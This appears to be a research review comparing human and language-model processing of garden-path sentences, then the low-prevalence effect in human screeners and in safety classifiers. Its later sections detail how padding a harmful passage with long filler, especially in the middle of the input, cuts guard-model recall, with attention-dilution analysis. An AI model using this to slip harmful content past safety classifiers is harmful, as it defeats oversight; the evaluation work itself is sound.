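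Newer models can answer questions about a sentence, so they can be compared with people more directly. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) gave people and 31 models the same questions about seven difficult structures, four of them garden paths. Each person saw one sentence, word by word, and had five seconds to answer one question about it. Some of the models can write out reasoning before they answer, and the researchers tested these with little or no reasoning and then with more. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people and for GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, and the change in GPT-5's score, in percentage points, at its high setting.

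| Structure | Example | People | GPT-5, low | Change at high setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden path | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 13.3 | 32 | +55 |
| Garden path | The complex houses married soldiers. | 18.5 | 45 | +36 |
| Garden path | The policeman saw the lights were off. | 29.7 | 45 | +47 |
| Garden path | The chef hired last month worked overtime. | 41.7 | 65 | +29 |
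| Stacked negatives | No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | 28.0 | 83 | −1 |
| Nested clauses | The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | 32.3 | 98 | 0 |
| Similar nouns | The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | 36.9 | 100 | −1 |

Without much reasoning, GPT-5 was nearly perfect on the last two structures but scored below chance on three of the four garden paths. The questions about garden paths have yes-or-no answers, so a score of 32% means that the model usually gave the wrong answer. More reasoning removed most of these errors, but it did not help every model. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), lost between 28 and 51 points on the garden paths.

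Most of the errors in the first row probably come from assuming that a hunter mentioned alongside a deer is hunting it, an inference that Christianson and colleagues controlled for. The comparison sentence, "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", has no garden path, but people were right about such sentences only 19.1% of the time, barely more often than about the misleading versions. GPT-5 did even worse on the comparison sentences than on the garden paths. On the other three garden paths, GPT-5 did better when the wording was clear, so their structure does seem to have misled it.

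As another test of similarity, Amouyal and colleagues ranked the seven structures by difficulty for people and for each model. The human and model rankings became more similar as models got larger, and the correlation reached 0.93 for OpenAI's o4-mini. But the ranking covers only seven structures, and people and models could find the same sentences hard for different reasons.

The length of a model's reasoning might show where it has trouble. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) examined an open reasoning model from DeepSeek. Its reasoning was slightly longer for garden-path sentences than for clear ones, and more than 1,000 tokens longer for comparative illusions, which are sentences such as "More people have been to Russia than I have" that sound fine but make no sense. The length also varied with how accurately people understood the sentences.

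The length of a model's reasoning is a poor measure of effort, though. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes gets stuck repeating itself, and it often writes more than a problem requires. When researchers asked it to solve mathematics problems with limits of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, it used about 8,000 regardless of the limit. Longer reasoning on a tricky sentence may mean that the model is correcting a misreading, or only that an odd sentence triggers more repetition.

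*What can LLMs tell us about the mechanisms behind polarity illusions* (Paape, 2026) avoided this problem by using the Pythia models, which were not trained as chat assistants or to reason step by step. The experiment compared models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text, and examined how each would continue an unfinished sentence.

One test used the sentence "The shareholders that no executives misled have ever filed a suit." In English, "ever" needs a negative such as "no" in the right position, and here "no" applies only to the executives. People sometimes overlook this error. Similarly, the misplaced "no" made most of the smaller models more likely to continue with words like "ever". The effect faded as models grew, and the largest did not show it.

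The second test used the beginning "No detail is too small to be". A detail can be too small to be noticed, so "noticed" is the logical ending. People readily accept "missed" and take the sentence to mean that nobody should miss any detail. The larger models were more likely than the smaller ones to favour words like "missed", but the effect in the largest model was still weaker than in people.

Increasing model size therefore removed one human-like error and strengthened another. Paape suggests that larger models learn the rule for "ever", but may also learn "No X is too Y to Z" as a stock phrase with its own meaning. A small model could get the second test right by ignoring the start of the sentence, because "too small to be" alone makes "noticed" likely, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee that a model has processed the whole sentence. GPT-5's 83% on stacked negatives suggests that later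 models can overcome this illusion, but in that test the model answered a question instead of continuing a sentence.

### Does better memory make models' errors different?

Oh and Linzen (2025) argue in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that models differ from human readers largely because they remember too well. People soon forget the exact words of a text, but a language model keeps a representation of every earlier word within its input limit, and these representations do not fade. People lose track of which noun goes with which verb in sentences with nested clauses. They may also accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because the nearby "table" interferes with "keys". Models make far fewer agreement errors like this one.

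Experiments that weaken models' memory offer some support for this argument. Models' predictions match human reading times better when researchers make the models attend more to recent words or give them only the last few words. GPT-5 scored 98% on nested clauses and 100% on similar nouns, which also fits the argument, since both structures strain human memory.

Garden paths are harder to explain this way. Psychologists often measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, which is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability that a model gives the word in its context. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) discusses the sentence "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef." Readers find out at "was" that somebody had fed the girl lamb. They take over 300 milliseconds longer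 to read that word and the next two than when the sentence begins "The girl who was fed the lamb". For the older model GPT-2, the difference in surprisal is about 4 bits. Each bit corresponds to roughly 2 milliseconds of reading time, so the model predicts a delay of only about 8 milliseconds.

Oh and Linzen suggest that models can keep several possible structures in mind at once, so that the correction comes as less of a shock. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this would work. Suppose a model gives the reading in which the girl feeds the lamb a weight of 0.9, and the correct reading 0.1. Suppose also that "was" has a probability of 0.0001 under the first and 0.2 under the second. The overall probability of "was" is then

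0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0201

which is a surprisal of 5.6 bits. If the model held only the wrong reading, the probability would be 0.0001 and the surprisal 13.3 bits.

Timkey and colleagues tested the idea with models that build explicit grammatical structures as they process a sentence, so they could vary the number of structures a model held from 1,000 down to one. They compared the predictions with the reading times of 2,000 people. Holding fewer structures increased the predicted delay, but it remained far too small, even when they deleted every structure consistent with the correct reading. In the invented example, losing the correct reading adds only 7.7 bits, or about 15 milliseconds, while a delay of 300 milliseconds would take 150 bits.

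The researchers conclude that something besides surprise must slow people down, such as going back to parse the sentence again. This counts against one version of the memory argument, in which people struggle because they can hold fewer readings in mind. It does not weaken the evidence on nested clauses and similar nouns.

Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that models have the advantage on the three structures that are not garden paths because those structures require a reader to keep track of a lot. A garden path requires the reader to discard an interpretation, and a large memory does not help with that. This explanation would fit both sets of results, and GPT-5's improvement with more reasoning is consistent with it, since written reasoning lets a model go back over the sentence. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture directly. Paape's results also show that an error can occur without a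 human memory limit, because the Pythia models share the illusion about small details but not the limit.

A model may also fail to use words that it still has access to. Oh and Linzen point out that a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can use a word from thousands of words earlier to predict what comes next. So a safety classifier that misses a harmful passage on page eleven probably still has access to it, unlike a tired reader who has forgotten it. But the classifier divides its attention weight between that passage and everything around it.

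## Rare harmful messages among ordinary ones

A person who checks messages all day can miss a harmful one because harmful messages are rare, even if every message is short and clear. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested this with a simulated clerical job in which participants handled 300 emails. Cyberattacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60 attacks), and they were significantly more likely to succeed at 1% than at the higher rates.

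Accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer. On a logarithmic curve, each halving of the frequency lowers accuracy by the same number of points, so going from 2% to 1% lowers it as much as going from 20% to 10%. Each participant saw only three attacks at the lowest frequency and could catch only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of them, so that end of the curve is an average of coarse scores. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found the same kind of curve when people searched images for objects, with an adjusted R² of 0.92.

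An automatic filter that removes most attacks makes the remaining ones rarer, so the person reading the filtered emails becomes more likely to miss them. Sawyer and Hancock call this the prevalence paradox. Suppose 200 of 1,000 emails are attacks and a filter removes 95% of those. The person now sees 10 attacks among 810 emails, or 1.2%. If the share they miss rises from 10% to 30%, they miss 3 attacks, compared with 20 without the filter. The filter is still worth having, but it reduces missed attacks by 85% rather than 95%.

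In his dissertation, Sawyer (2015), one of the same researchers, found that in simulations of driving, cyberattacks and battlefield decisions, people were more accurate when targets were more frequent.

### A shifted threshold or an early stop

The idea comes from research on visual search. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for targets in pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found this prevalence effect in searches for driving hazards, weapons in baggage and signs of cancer in mammograms, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

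There are two main explanations. People may shift their decision threshold, so that they need stronger evidence before they report a target. Or they may stop searching too early, before they reach it. Signal detection theory helps to separate these by using the false positive rate (*F*) as well as the hit rate (*H*), which is the human equivalent of unsafe recall:

*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

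The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well someone tells targets from everything else. The criterion, *c*, measures how reluctant they are to report a target.

This example uses figures from Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), in which ten people looked for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds, fruit and vegetables. The last two columns come from applying the formulas to their average scores.

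| Trials with a tool | Tools missed | False positive rate | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Misses tripled while sensitivity stayed the same, as expected if the threshold had shifted. If people had only stopped searching earlier, hits and false positives should have fallen by a similar proportion, because they would have seen fewer tools and fewer objects they could mistake for one. As the hit rate fell from 90% to 69%, the false positive rate would have fallen from 0.70% to about 0.54%, and *d*′ would have dropped to about 3.0. The false positive rate actually fell by more than 90%, although the rates before and after the drop are each based on fewer than ten errors.

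Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion was higher by 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which is a sign of publication bias, so the true figure may be lower.

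People also stop searching early when targets are rare. Response times can show this directly, but *d*′ and *c* can't because they are calculated from yes-or-no answers. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that both the criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" changed with the frequency of targets. They concluded that rarity affects both how much evidence people need and how soon they give up. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* supports this with eye tracking, which showed that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. But early stopping can't directly explain misses in a display that people monitor continuously, because there is no separate search to abandon. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds,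 not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, reject it as the explanation for that kind of task.

People sometimes miss a target they have seen because they press the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff let another ten people press a key to reverse their previous answer. These people missed 4%, 10% and 10% of the tools as the tools became rarer, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had often noticed the tool but pressed "absent" out of habit. Answers in this task took less than three seconds on average, so hasty key presses may matter less in jobs where people take longer. Radiologists, for example, spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and a large study cited by Fleck and Mitroff found no significant effect of rarity on their accuracy.

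Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted by almost one standard deviation more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was no target, which may strengthen the habit of answering that there is none. Without feedback, the effect can reverse. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, people who sorted items one at a time began to apply a category more broadly as its members became rarer. A moderator who seldom hears about mistakes might therefore miss fewer harmful messages than the experiments with feedback suggest, or start to flag harmless ones.

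### Harmful sentences in a numbered list

Ghorbanpour and Fraser ran a comparable test on three small open models, LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each prompt contained a numbered list of sentences drawn at random from social media posts and Wikipedia comments, and the model had to return the numbers of the harmful sentences. The instructions defined the type of harm and included a short example.

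In one experiment, the prompt was 600, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,000 tokens long, and harmful sentences made up 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of it. Sentences averaged about 30 tokens, so the prompts contained roughly 20 to 200 sentences, and the shortest prompt had only one harmful sentence at the 5% level. The researchers repeated each setting 128 times with a fresh random selection. Recall fell as harmful sentences became rarer. Qwen and Mistral, which accept longer inputs than LLaMA, showed the same pattern at 15,000 and 30,000 tokens.

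Lowering the harmful share of a fixed-length list also removes harmful sentences, which could reduce recall by itself. The dilution experiment avoided this by keeping the number of harmful sentences constant and adding harmless ones, so a list with 10 harmful sentences could grow from 20 sentences to 200. Recall still fell, so the added harmless sentences must have caused the drop, but the greater length could have contributed because the experiment had no control like Chen and colleagues'.

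### The peak at a quarter

The models' overall scores were highest when about a quarter of the text was harmful. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that models have an implicit expectation of how common harmful content is. But macro-F1, the measure they used, depends on the proportion of harmful text even if the model's behaviour does not change.

F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged sentences that really are harmful:

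F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless sentences. The table shows a hypothetical classifier that always flags 80% of harmful sentences and 10% of harmless ones.

| Harmful share | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% | 69 |
| 25% | 80% | 10% | 73% | 84 |
| 50% | 80% | 10% | 89% | 85 |

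Its macro-F1 rises steeply up to 25% and then levels off, much like the real models' scores, so the rise is weak evidence of a built-in expectation. Adding harmless sentences also lowers precision automatically, so the drop in recall is better evidence that the models were missing more of the harmful ones.

The real models, however, flagged sentences more readily when harm was common, just as people's criterion shifts. Their recall and precision on harmful sentences kept improving as the share of harmful sentences rose to 50%, but macro-F1 stalled or declined because the models also mislabelled more of the harmless sentences.

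### How many sentences, and which ones

The models estimated how many sentences were harmful better than they identified which ones. When LLaMA-3-8B classified sentences one at a time, it over-flagged even more for hate speech than for toxic comments, with a false positive rate of about 60%. In the lists, it flagged close to the true share. If a model flags about 5% of a list, its false positive rate can't be much above 5%, so presenting the sentences together made LLaMA far less likely to flag harmless ones.

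On hate speech and offensive language, LLaMA's macro-F1 was slightly higher when it judged sentences in lists with 5% or 10% harmful content than when it judged the same sentences separately. From 25% upwards, macro-F1 was higher for separate judgements. Recall was lower for the lists throughout.

A model can flag the right number of sentences without flagging the right ones. If a list of 200 sentences contains 10 harmful ones and the model flags 10, of which only 5 are harmful, its count is correct but it has missed half of the harmful sentences. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that seeing many sentences together helps a model estimate how many are harmful but doesn't give it enough evidence to pick them out. The answer format may also contribute, because a model could recognise a harmful sentence but return the wrong list number for it. Asking it to copy out the sentences instead would test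 this.

A safety classifier that gives the whole input one label can get that label right by luck. If the only harmful sentence is on page eleven and the classifier flags a harmless one on page three, it still correctly labels the input harmful, but it has not reliably detected the harm.

### Position and implicit harm

To test the effect of position, Ghorbanpour and Fraser put the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third of the list, or spread them throughout. LLaMA and Qwen detected them best at the beginning and worst at the end. Mistral mostly followed this pattern, but detected toxic and offensive sentences slightly better in the middle than at the beginning. The researchers suggest that this is because Mistral's attention is limited to a moving window of text, but they did not test the idea.

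Each of these lists was 1,500 tokens long, or about 50 sentences, and 25% of the sentences (12 or 13) were harmful. When the harmful sentences were all placed in one third of the list, they made up about three-quarters of that third. The result therefore concerns dense clusters of harmful sentences and may not apply to a single harmful request in a long document. The models also had to give the harmful sentences' numbers in ascending order, so a model that ended its answer too soon would miss sentences near the end even if it had processed them properly.

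The models were also worse at detecting implicit harm, such as a remark without slurs or threats that a group should stay where it belongs. The table shows the models' recall, in per cent, when they judged sentences one at a time.

| Model | Hate speech, explicit | Hate speech, implicit | Offensive, explicit | Offensive, implicit | Toxic, explicit | Toxic, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
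| LLaMA-3-8B | 96 | 88 | 94 | 81 | 99 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89 | 69 | 87 | 59 | 98 | 88 |
| Mistral-7B | 98 | 89 | 90 | 72 | 99 | 95 |

Qwen has the largest gaps, but it also flags the fewest harmless sentences. LLaMA's gaps are smaller partly because it flags most of its input.

Explicit harm was easier to detect than implicit harm in the lists, as it was in single sentences. Surrounding text therefore can't be the only cause of the gap. The researchers compared the two types of harm in lists of only one length, so their results do not show whether adding harmless text reduces detection of implicit harm more than explicit harm.

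### Where people and models match

People and models both miss a larger share of harmful items when those items are rare, and both become less inclined to flag anything. In people, mostly the criterion (*c*) changes, while sensitivity (*d*′) stays about the same. Ghorbanpour and Fraser do not report either measure for models, and a fall in both recall and precision is not enough to tell which one changed.

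A hypothetical comparison shows why. Suppose a list of 20 sentences contains 10 harmful ones, and a model flags 10 sentences, 8 of them correctly. Its recall is 80%, its false positive rate is 20%, and its *d*′ is 1.7. In the earlier example of 200 sentences, recall and precision were both 50%, but the false positive rate was only 2.6%, which gives a *d*′ of 1.9. The model misses a much larger share of the harmful sentences in the longer list, although its *d*′ is slightly higher. If real models behave like this, a lower flagging threshold would recover much of the lost recall.

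The causes may also differ. A person's expectations carry over from one email to the next, but a model that receives each email in a separate prompt doesn't see the others, so the rarity of attacks cannot affect its verdict. The lists put rare and common items in the same prompt, which is more like asking a moderator to read a whole discussion thread than to work through an inbox. A model also processes the entire list before it answers, so unlike a person it can't stop reading early, though it may stop writing early. Asking a model to check its list might serve the same purpose as Fleck and Mitroff's correction key. If the model then added sentences it had missed, some of its errors would be failures to act.

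The lists were also artificial, made of random sentences with no storyline. Ghorbanpour and Fraser say this may make the task easier, because the model does not have to follow harmful content through a flowing text. In a real thread, an earlier message can change what a later one means. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better, although Paape's results show that larger models still make some errors.

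## Fifteen safety classifiers tested on padded inputs

Unlike the small models that identified harmful sentences in a numbered list, a safety classifier gives one label to its whole input, even if that input is a long document with a single harmful passage. Chen and colleagues measured how well such classifiers perform as the document gets longer.

The researchers used about 15,200 passages labelled harmful or harmless, drawn from 17 public safety benchmarks. Most were requests to a chatbot, and the rest were chatbot replies. They surrounded each passage with filtered Wikipedia text to reach one of eight total lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words. The passage appeared at one of five positions, and the filler was either random or on a related subject.

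Between the shortest and longest inputs, average unsafe recall fell by 50 percentage points, while the average false positive rate rose by only 1.3 points. These averages cover fifteen results from thirteen classifiers. Two of the classifiers, both Qwen3Guard models, can also answer "controversial", so the team scored each one twice, counting that answer as unsafe in the strict version and safe in the loose one. The table gives eight of the fifteen results, in per cent.

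| Classifier | Recall, 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | False positives, 256 words | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 22.2 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 88.4 | 78.5 | 63.3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 18.5 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 | 15.3 | 4.8 |
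| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.4 | 47.3 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 25.1 | 7.9 | 15.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 7.9 | 1.8 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 16.3 | 43.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5 | 21.6 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 |

*WildGuard* (2024) introduced an open moderation tool of the same name that detects harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals. At 256 words, WildGuard caught almost the same share of harmful passages as GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B. At 32,768 words, it caught about one in a thousand. At that length, 39.7% of its outputs were unreadable, and because Chen and colleagues score these as errors, its false positive rate appears to rise to 43%. Nearly all of its readable outputs on harmful inputs were "safe".

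GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B still caught 68.9% at that length. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes it as a model that reasons about a developer-written policy. Reasoning can't fully explain its better result, because GuardReasoner-8B and NemotronReasoning-4B also write out their reasoning, and they lost 44 and 63 points of recall. PolyGuard-7B, which only outputs a label, did better than either. The two classifiers in the contrast also differ in size, base model and training, which the test did not vary separately.

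All the classifiers have between 4 and 20 billion parameters. Research from May 2026 found that newer and much larger models also miss more harmful behaviour in long transcripts.

### Lower sensitivity and a higher threshold

Chen and colleagues tested harmless passages at every length, so their results can show whether models became worse at telling harmful text from harmless text or only more reluctant to flag anything. The results for numbered lists could not separate these two effects. The next table gives sensitivity (*d*′) and criterion (*c*) for four classifiers that almost never produced unreadable outputs.

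| Classifier | *d*′, 256 words | *d*′, 32,768 words | *c*, 256 words | *c*, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-7B | 1.8 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 2.1 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 2.2 | 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

When the inputs were padded, the classifiers' sensitivity fell by roughly half, and they needed stronger evidence before they flagged an input. People searching for rare tools also needed stronger evidence, but their sensitivity did not fall.

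Lowering the flagging threshold would recover only part of the lost recall. If a developer lowered Qwen3Guard-Gen's threshold on the longest inputs until its false positive rate returned to 15%, recall would rise from 33% to about 59%, assuming its scores follow normal distributions. Its recall on the shortest inputs was 88%.

### Where the passage sits and what surrounds it

Classifiers caught more passages at the beginning or end of an input than in the middle. For requests, the difference grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. For chatbot replies, it grew from almost nothing to 18 points, and classifiers caught the most passages at the beginning at every length. Chen and colleagues suggest that classifiers use the fixed text around a user's turn to locate the request, and the opening of a reply to judge the rest. If this pattern holds, page eleven of twenty is close to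 where a classifier would be most likely to miss the shoplifting question.

Filler on a related subject reduced recall slightly less than random filler did, leaving it 1.7 to 4.5 points higher depending on length. By contrast, only related words made Connelly's readers misunderstand the story. Chen and colleagues propose that related text keeps a classifier sensitive to risk. If so, it might also cause more false alarms, but they compared the two kinds of filler only on harmful passages.

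To test whether the problem was specific to English Wikipedia, the team ran six of the classifiers on 800 passages placed in three other kinds of filler. Recall fell by 41 points in real chatbot conversations, 35 in computer code and 33 in Chinese Wikipedia text. The kind of filler mattered as well as the amount. At 256 words, the classifiers caught 84% of the passages in code but only 69% of the same passages in conversations.

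An independent test found a smaller effect. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) studied systems that look up documents and add them to a user's question. They attached five harmless Wikipedia extracts to each of 6,795 harmful questions and compared five classifiers' verdicts with and without the extracts. On average, 10.9% of the verdicts changed, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. The share of harmful questions missed rose by 7.3 percentage points.

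Llama Guard 4 did worst in that test, with 24% of its verdicts changing, about nine in ten of them for the worse. The average loss was still small compared with Chen and colleagues' results at a similar length, such as the 28 points that Llama Guard 3 lost between 256 and 1,024 words. The layout may explain some of the difference, because She and colleagues joined the question to the documents with a standard template, which probably makes the question easier to find than an unmarked passage in the middle of an article.

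They also found that adding one document changed many verdicts but going up to ten changed few more, and concluded that length was unlikely to be the main cause. But the total number of changed verdicts can stay level while recall falls. For Llama Guard 3, new errors made up 50% of the changed verdicts with one document and 75% with ten.

### Separating length from dilution

Chen and colleagues filled their control inputs with copies of the harmful passage, so these inputs show how far recall falls when length increases but the harmful content isn't diluted. The figures are averages for the thirteen classifiers, using the strict versions of the Qwen3Guard models.

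| Text around the harmful passage | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 32,768 words | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
| Copies of the passage | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

At face value, length accounts for about a third of the loss and dilution for the rest. But repeating a passage gives the classifiers more chances to detect it, which could hide some of the loss caused by length, so the true length effect may be larger than 17.9 points.

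Some of that effect comes from the context limit. WildGuard's base model accepts about 32,000 tokens, and 32,768 English words come to more than 40,000 tokens. But the limit can't explain why WildGuard's recall had already dropped to 13.7% at 4,096 words.

Another way to isolate length is to add text that carries no information. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put up to 30,000 tokens of padding between the facts of a problem and its question. With essays as padding, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the facts and question of 970 out of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the padding was blank space, and even when the researchers hid the padding from the model's attention, so they concluded that length alone hurts performance.

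*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) disputes the evidence from hidden padding. Hiding tokens leaves their positions in place, so the model has to work across a gap of thousands of positions, which does not occur in training. When a small model was tested on finding a four-digit code, hiding the padding at 32,000 tokens lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same padding visible did not lower it at all. But blank space did hurt the same model's performance on multiple-choice questions, so length may matter more for answering a problem than for finding a fact. Judging whether a request is harmful could involve both.

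### The arithmetic of attention dilution

Dilution has a simple explanation in the way attention weights work. Suppose an input has *h* harmful tokens and *m* filler tokens. An attention head gives each filler token the score *s* and each harmful token the higher score *s* + *d*. Putting these scores into the formula for attention weights, the harmful passage's total share is

*h* e<sup>*s*+*d*</sup> / (*h* e<sup>*s*+*d*</sup> + *m* e<sup>*s*</sup>) = *h* e<sup>*d*</sup> / (*h* e<sup>*d*</sup> + *m*)

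With 50 harmful tokens and a gap of 3, each harmful token gets e<sup>3</sup>, or about 20, times as much weight as a filler token, so the passage has the same total weight as 1,004 filler tokens. The last column of the table shows the gap needed for the passage to keep half of the attention.

| Filler tokens | Share of the harmful passage, gap of 3 | Gap needed for a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 83% | 1.4 |
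| 1,000 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 4,000 | 20% | 4.4 |
| 16,000 | 6% | 5.8 |
| 32,000 | 3% | 6.5 |

At 32,000 tokens, the head still ranks every harmful token above every filler token. The filler gets most of the attention only because there is so much of it. Each time the amount of filler doubles, the gap between harmful and filler scores must grow by another 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to keep the harmful tokens' share of attention constant. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that the required gap grows with the logarithm of length, and shows that an alternative formula avoids this because it can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero.

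In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove a related limit. If the highest and lowest scores in an attention head differ by at most δ, no single token among *n* can receive more than e<sup>δ</sup>/*n* of the attention. They measured an average δ of 5.8 across the heads of Gemma 7B as it read about 4,000 tokens of code. At that value, a token can receive at most 8.4% of the attention among 4,000 tokens and 0.8% among 40,000. But δ reached 32.7 in one head, too high for the limit to have any practical effect at these lengths.

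Chen and colleagues examined attention in six of the classifiers and found that the harmful passage's share fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between 256 and 32,768 words. In the table above, it falls by a factor of 27. The calculation overstates the drop because it describes a single head with a modest gap, while the measurement averages over every head in every layer. If two heads out of ten had a gap of 8 instead of 3, the passage's share in those two would fall only from 99.9% to 82%, and the average for all ten would fall from 87% to 19%, a factor of 4.6. Much of the attention in real heads also goes to the template's fixed text, and many of the harmful passages were longer than 50 tokens.

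A harmful passage can receive a smaller share of attention without changing the classifier's verdict. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that an attention head passes on a weighted sum of information from the tokens it attends to. If the filler's contributions cancel out or are discarded, only the harmful passage's smaller contribution remains, and the next step of the network can scale it back up. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether dilution causes missed harm.

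### From attention to the verdict

Chen and colleagues looked for dilution at the last token of the input, where the classifier produces its label. As the input grew, attention shifted from the harmful passage to the filler, while the template's share fell only slightly in most models. The margin between the "unsafe" and "safe" scores shrank in all six classifiers, and several of them labeled many harmful inputs "safe". In the inputs made of copies, the passage kept its share of attention and the margin showed no general decline.

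The six classifiers did not include WildGuard or ShieldGemma, the two whose recall fell to nearly zero. Those two may have failed for other reasons, such as inputs longer than they were built to handle.

Attention, margin and recall all fall with length, so the team then checked whether they are still related after accounting for length. They averaged each measure for each of the 48 combinations of six classifiers and eight lengths. They then used partial correlation, which estimates how closely two measures are related after removing what a third, here the logarithm of length, can predict.

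| Pair of measures | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on the passage and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention on the passage and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

All three partial correlations are statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but the 48 points are not independent, because each classifier supplies eight. The analysis also doesn't control for lasting differences between classifiers. If PolyGuard gives harmful passages more attention than Llama Guard 3 at every length and also detects more of them, that alone would produce a positive correlation, even if dilution had no effect within either model. Margin and recall are almost bound to correlate, because the sign of the margin determines the label.

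The 5% of attention heads that attended most to the harmful passage supplied between 28% and 52% of the total attention to it. To find heads that attended more to the passage than to filler, the researchers divided each head's average attention per passage token by its average attention per filler token. They then chose the 5% of heads that ranked highest by this ratio across all eight lengths. Most of these heads were 40% to 70% of the way through the network.

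Safety training seems to strengthen the attention heads that focus on harmful text rather than create them. The heads that attended most to the harmful passage were largely the same before and after training. But at 32,768 words, the top 5% of heads accounted for 8 to 20 percentage points more of the attention on the passage in the classifier than in the original model.

### Changing what the classifier attends to

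Correlations can't show that lost attention causes a model to miss harm, so Chen and colleagues also intervened in the six classifiers on inputs of at least 8,192 words. They first controlled which text the models could attend to.

| Text visible besides the template | Inputs flagged |
|---|---|
| Everything | 47.8% |
| Only the harmful passage | 70.2% |
| Only an equal amount of random filler | 24.0% |

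Hiding the filler raised recall by 22 points. This shows that the harmful passage, in its original position, still contains enough evidence for a correct verdict, and that the filler stops the classifier from using it. In the last row, the classifiers flagged 24% of inputs with no harmful text visible, so some of their correct verdicts on the full inputs may not have depended on the harmful passage.

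The 47.8% is higher than the same six classifiers' average recall in the main test, which was about 40% at 16,384 words and 29% at 32,768. Comparing the 47.8% only with the other two rows is therefore safer. The estimated gain from hiding filler may also be too low if the gap in positions that Liu describes disrupts classifiers as it does other models.

Hiding the filler removes both its content and the attention it draws, so the result doesn't isolate dilution as the cause. In a second intervention, which isolated dilution better, the researchers left all the text visible and multiplied the attention that the selected heads gave to the harmful passage at the last token, scaling the other weights down to compensate. Recall rose by 1.5 points when they doubled this attention, 3.8 when they quadrupled it and 6.4 when they multiplied it by eight. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads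 changed recall by at most 0.3 points.

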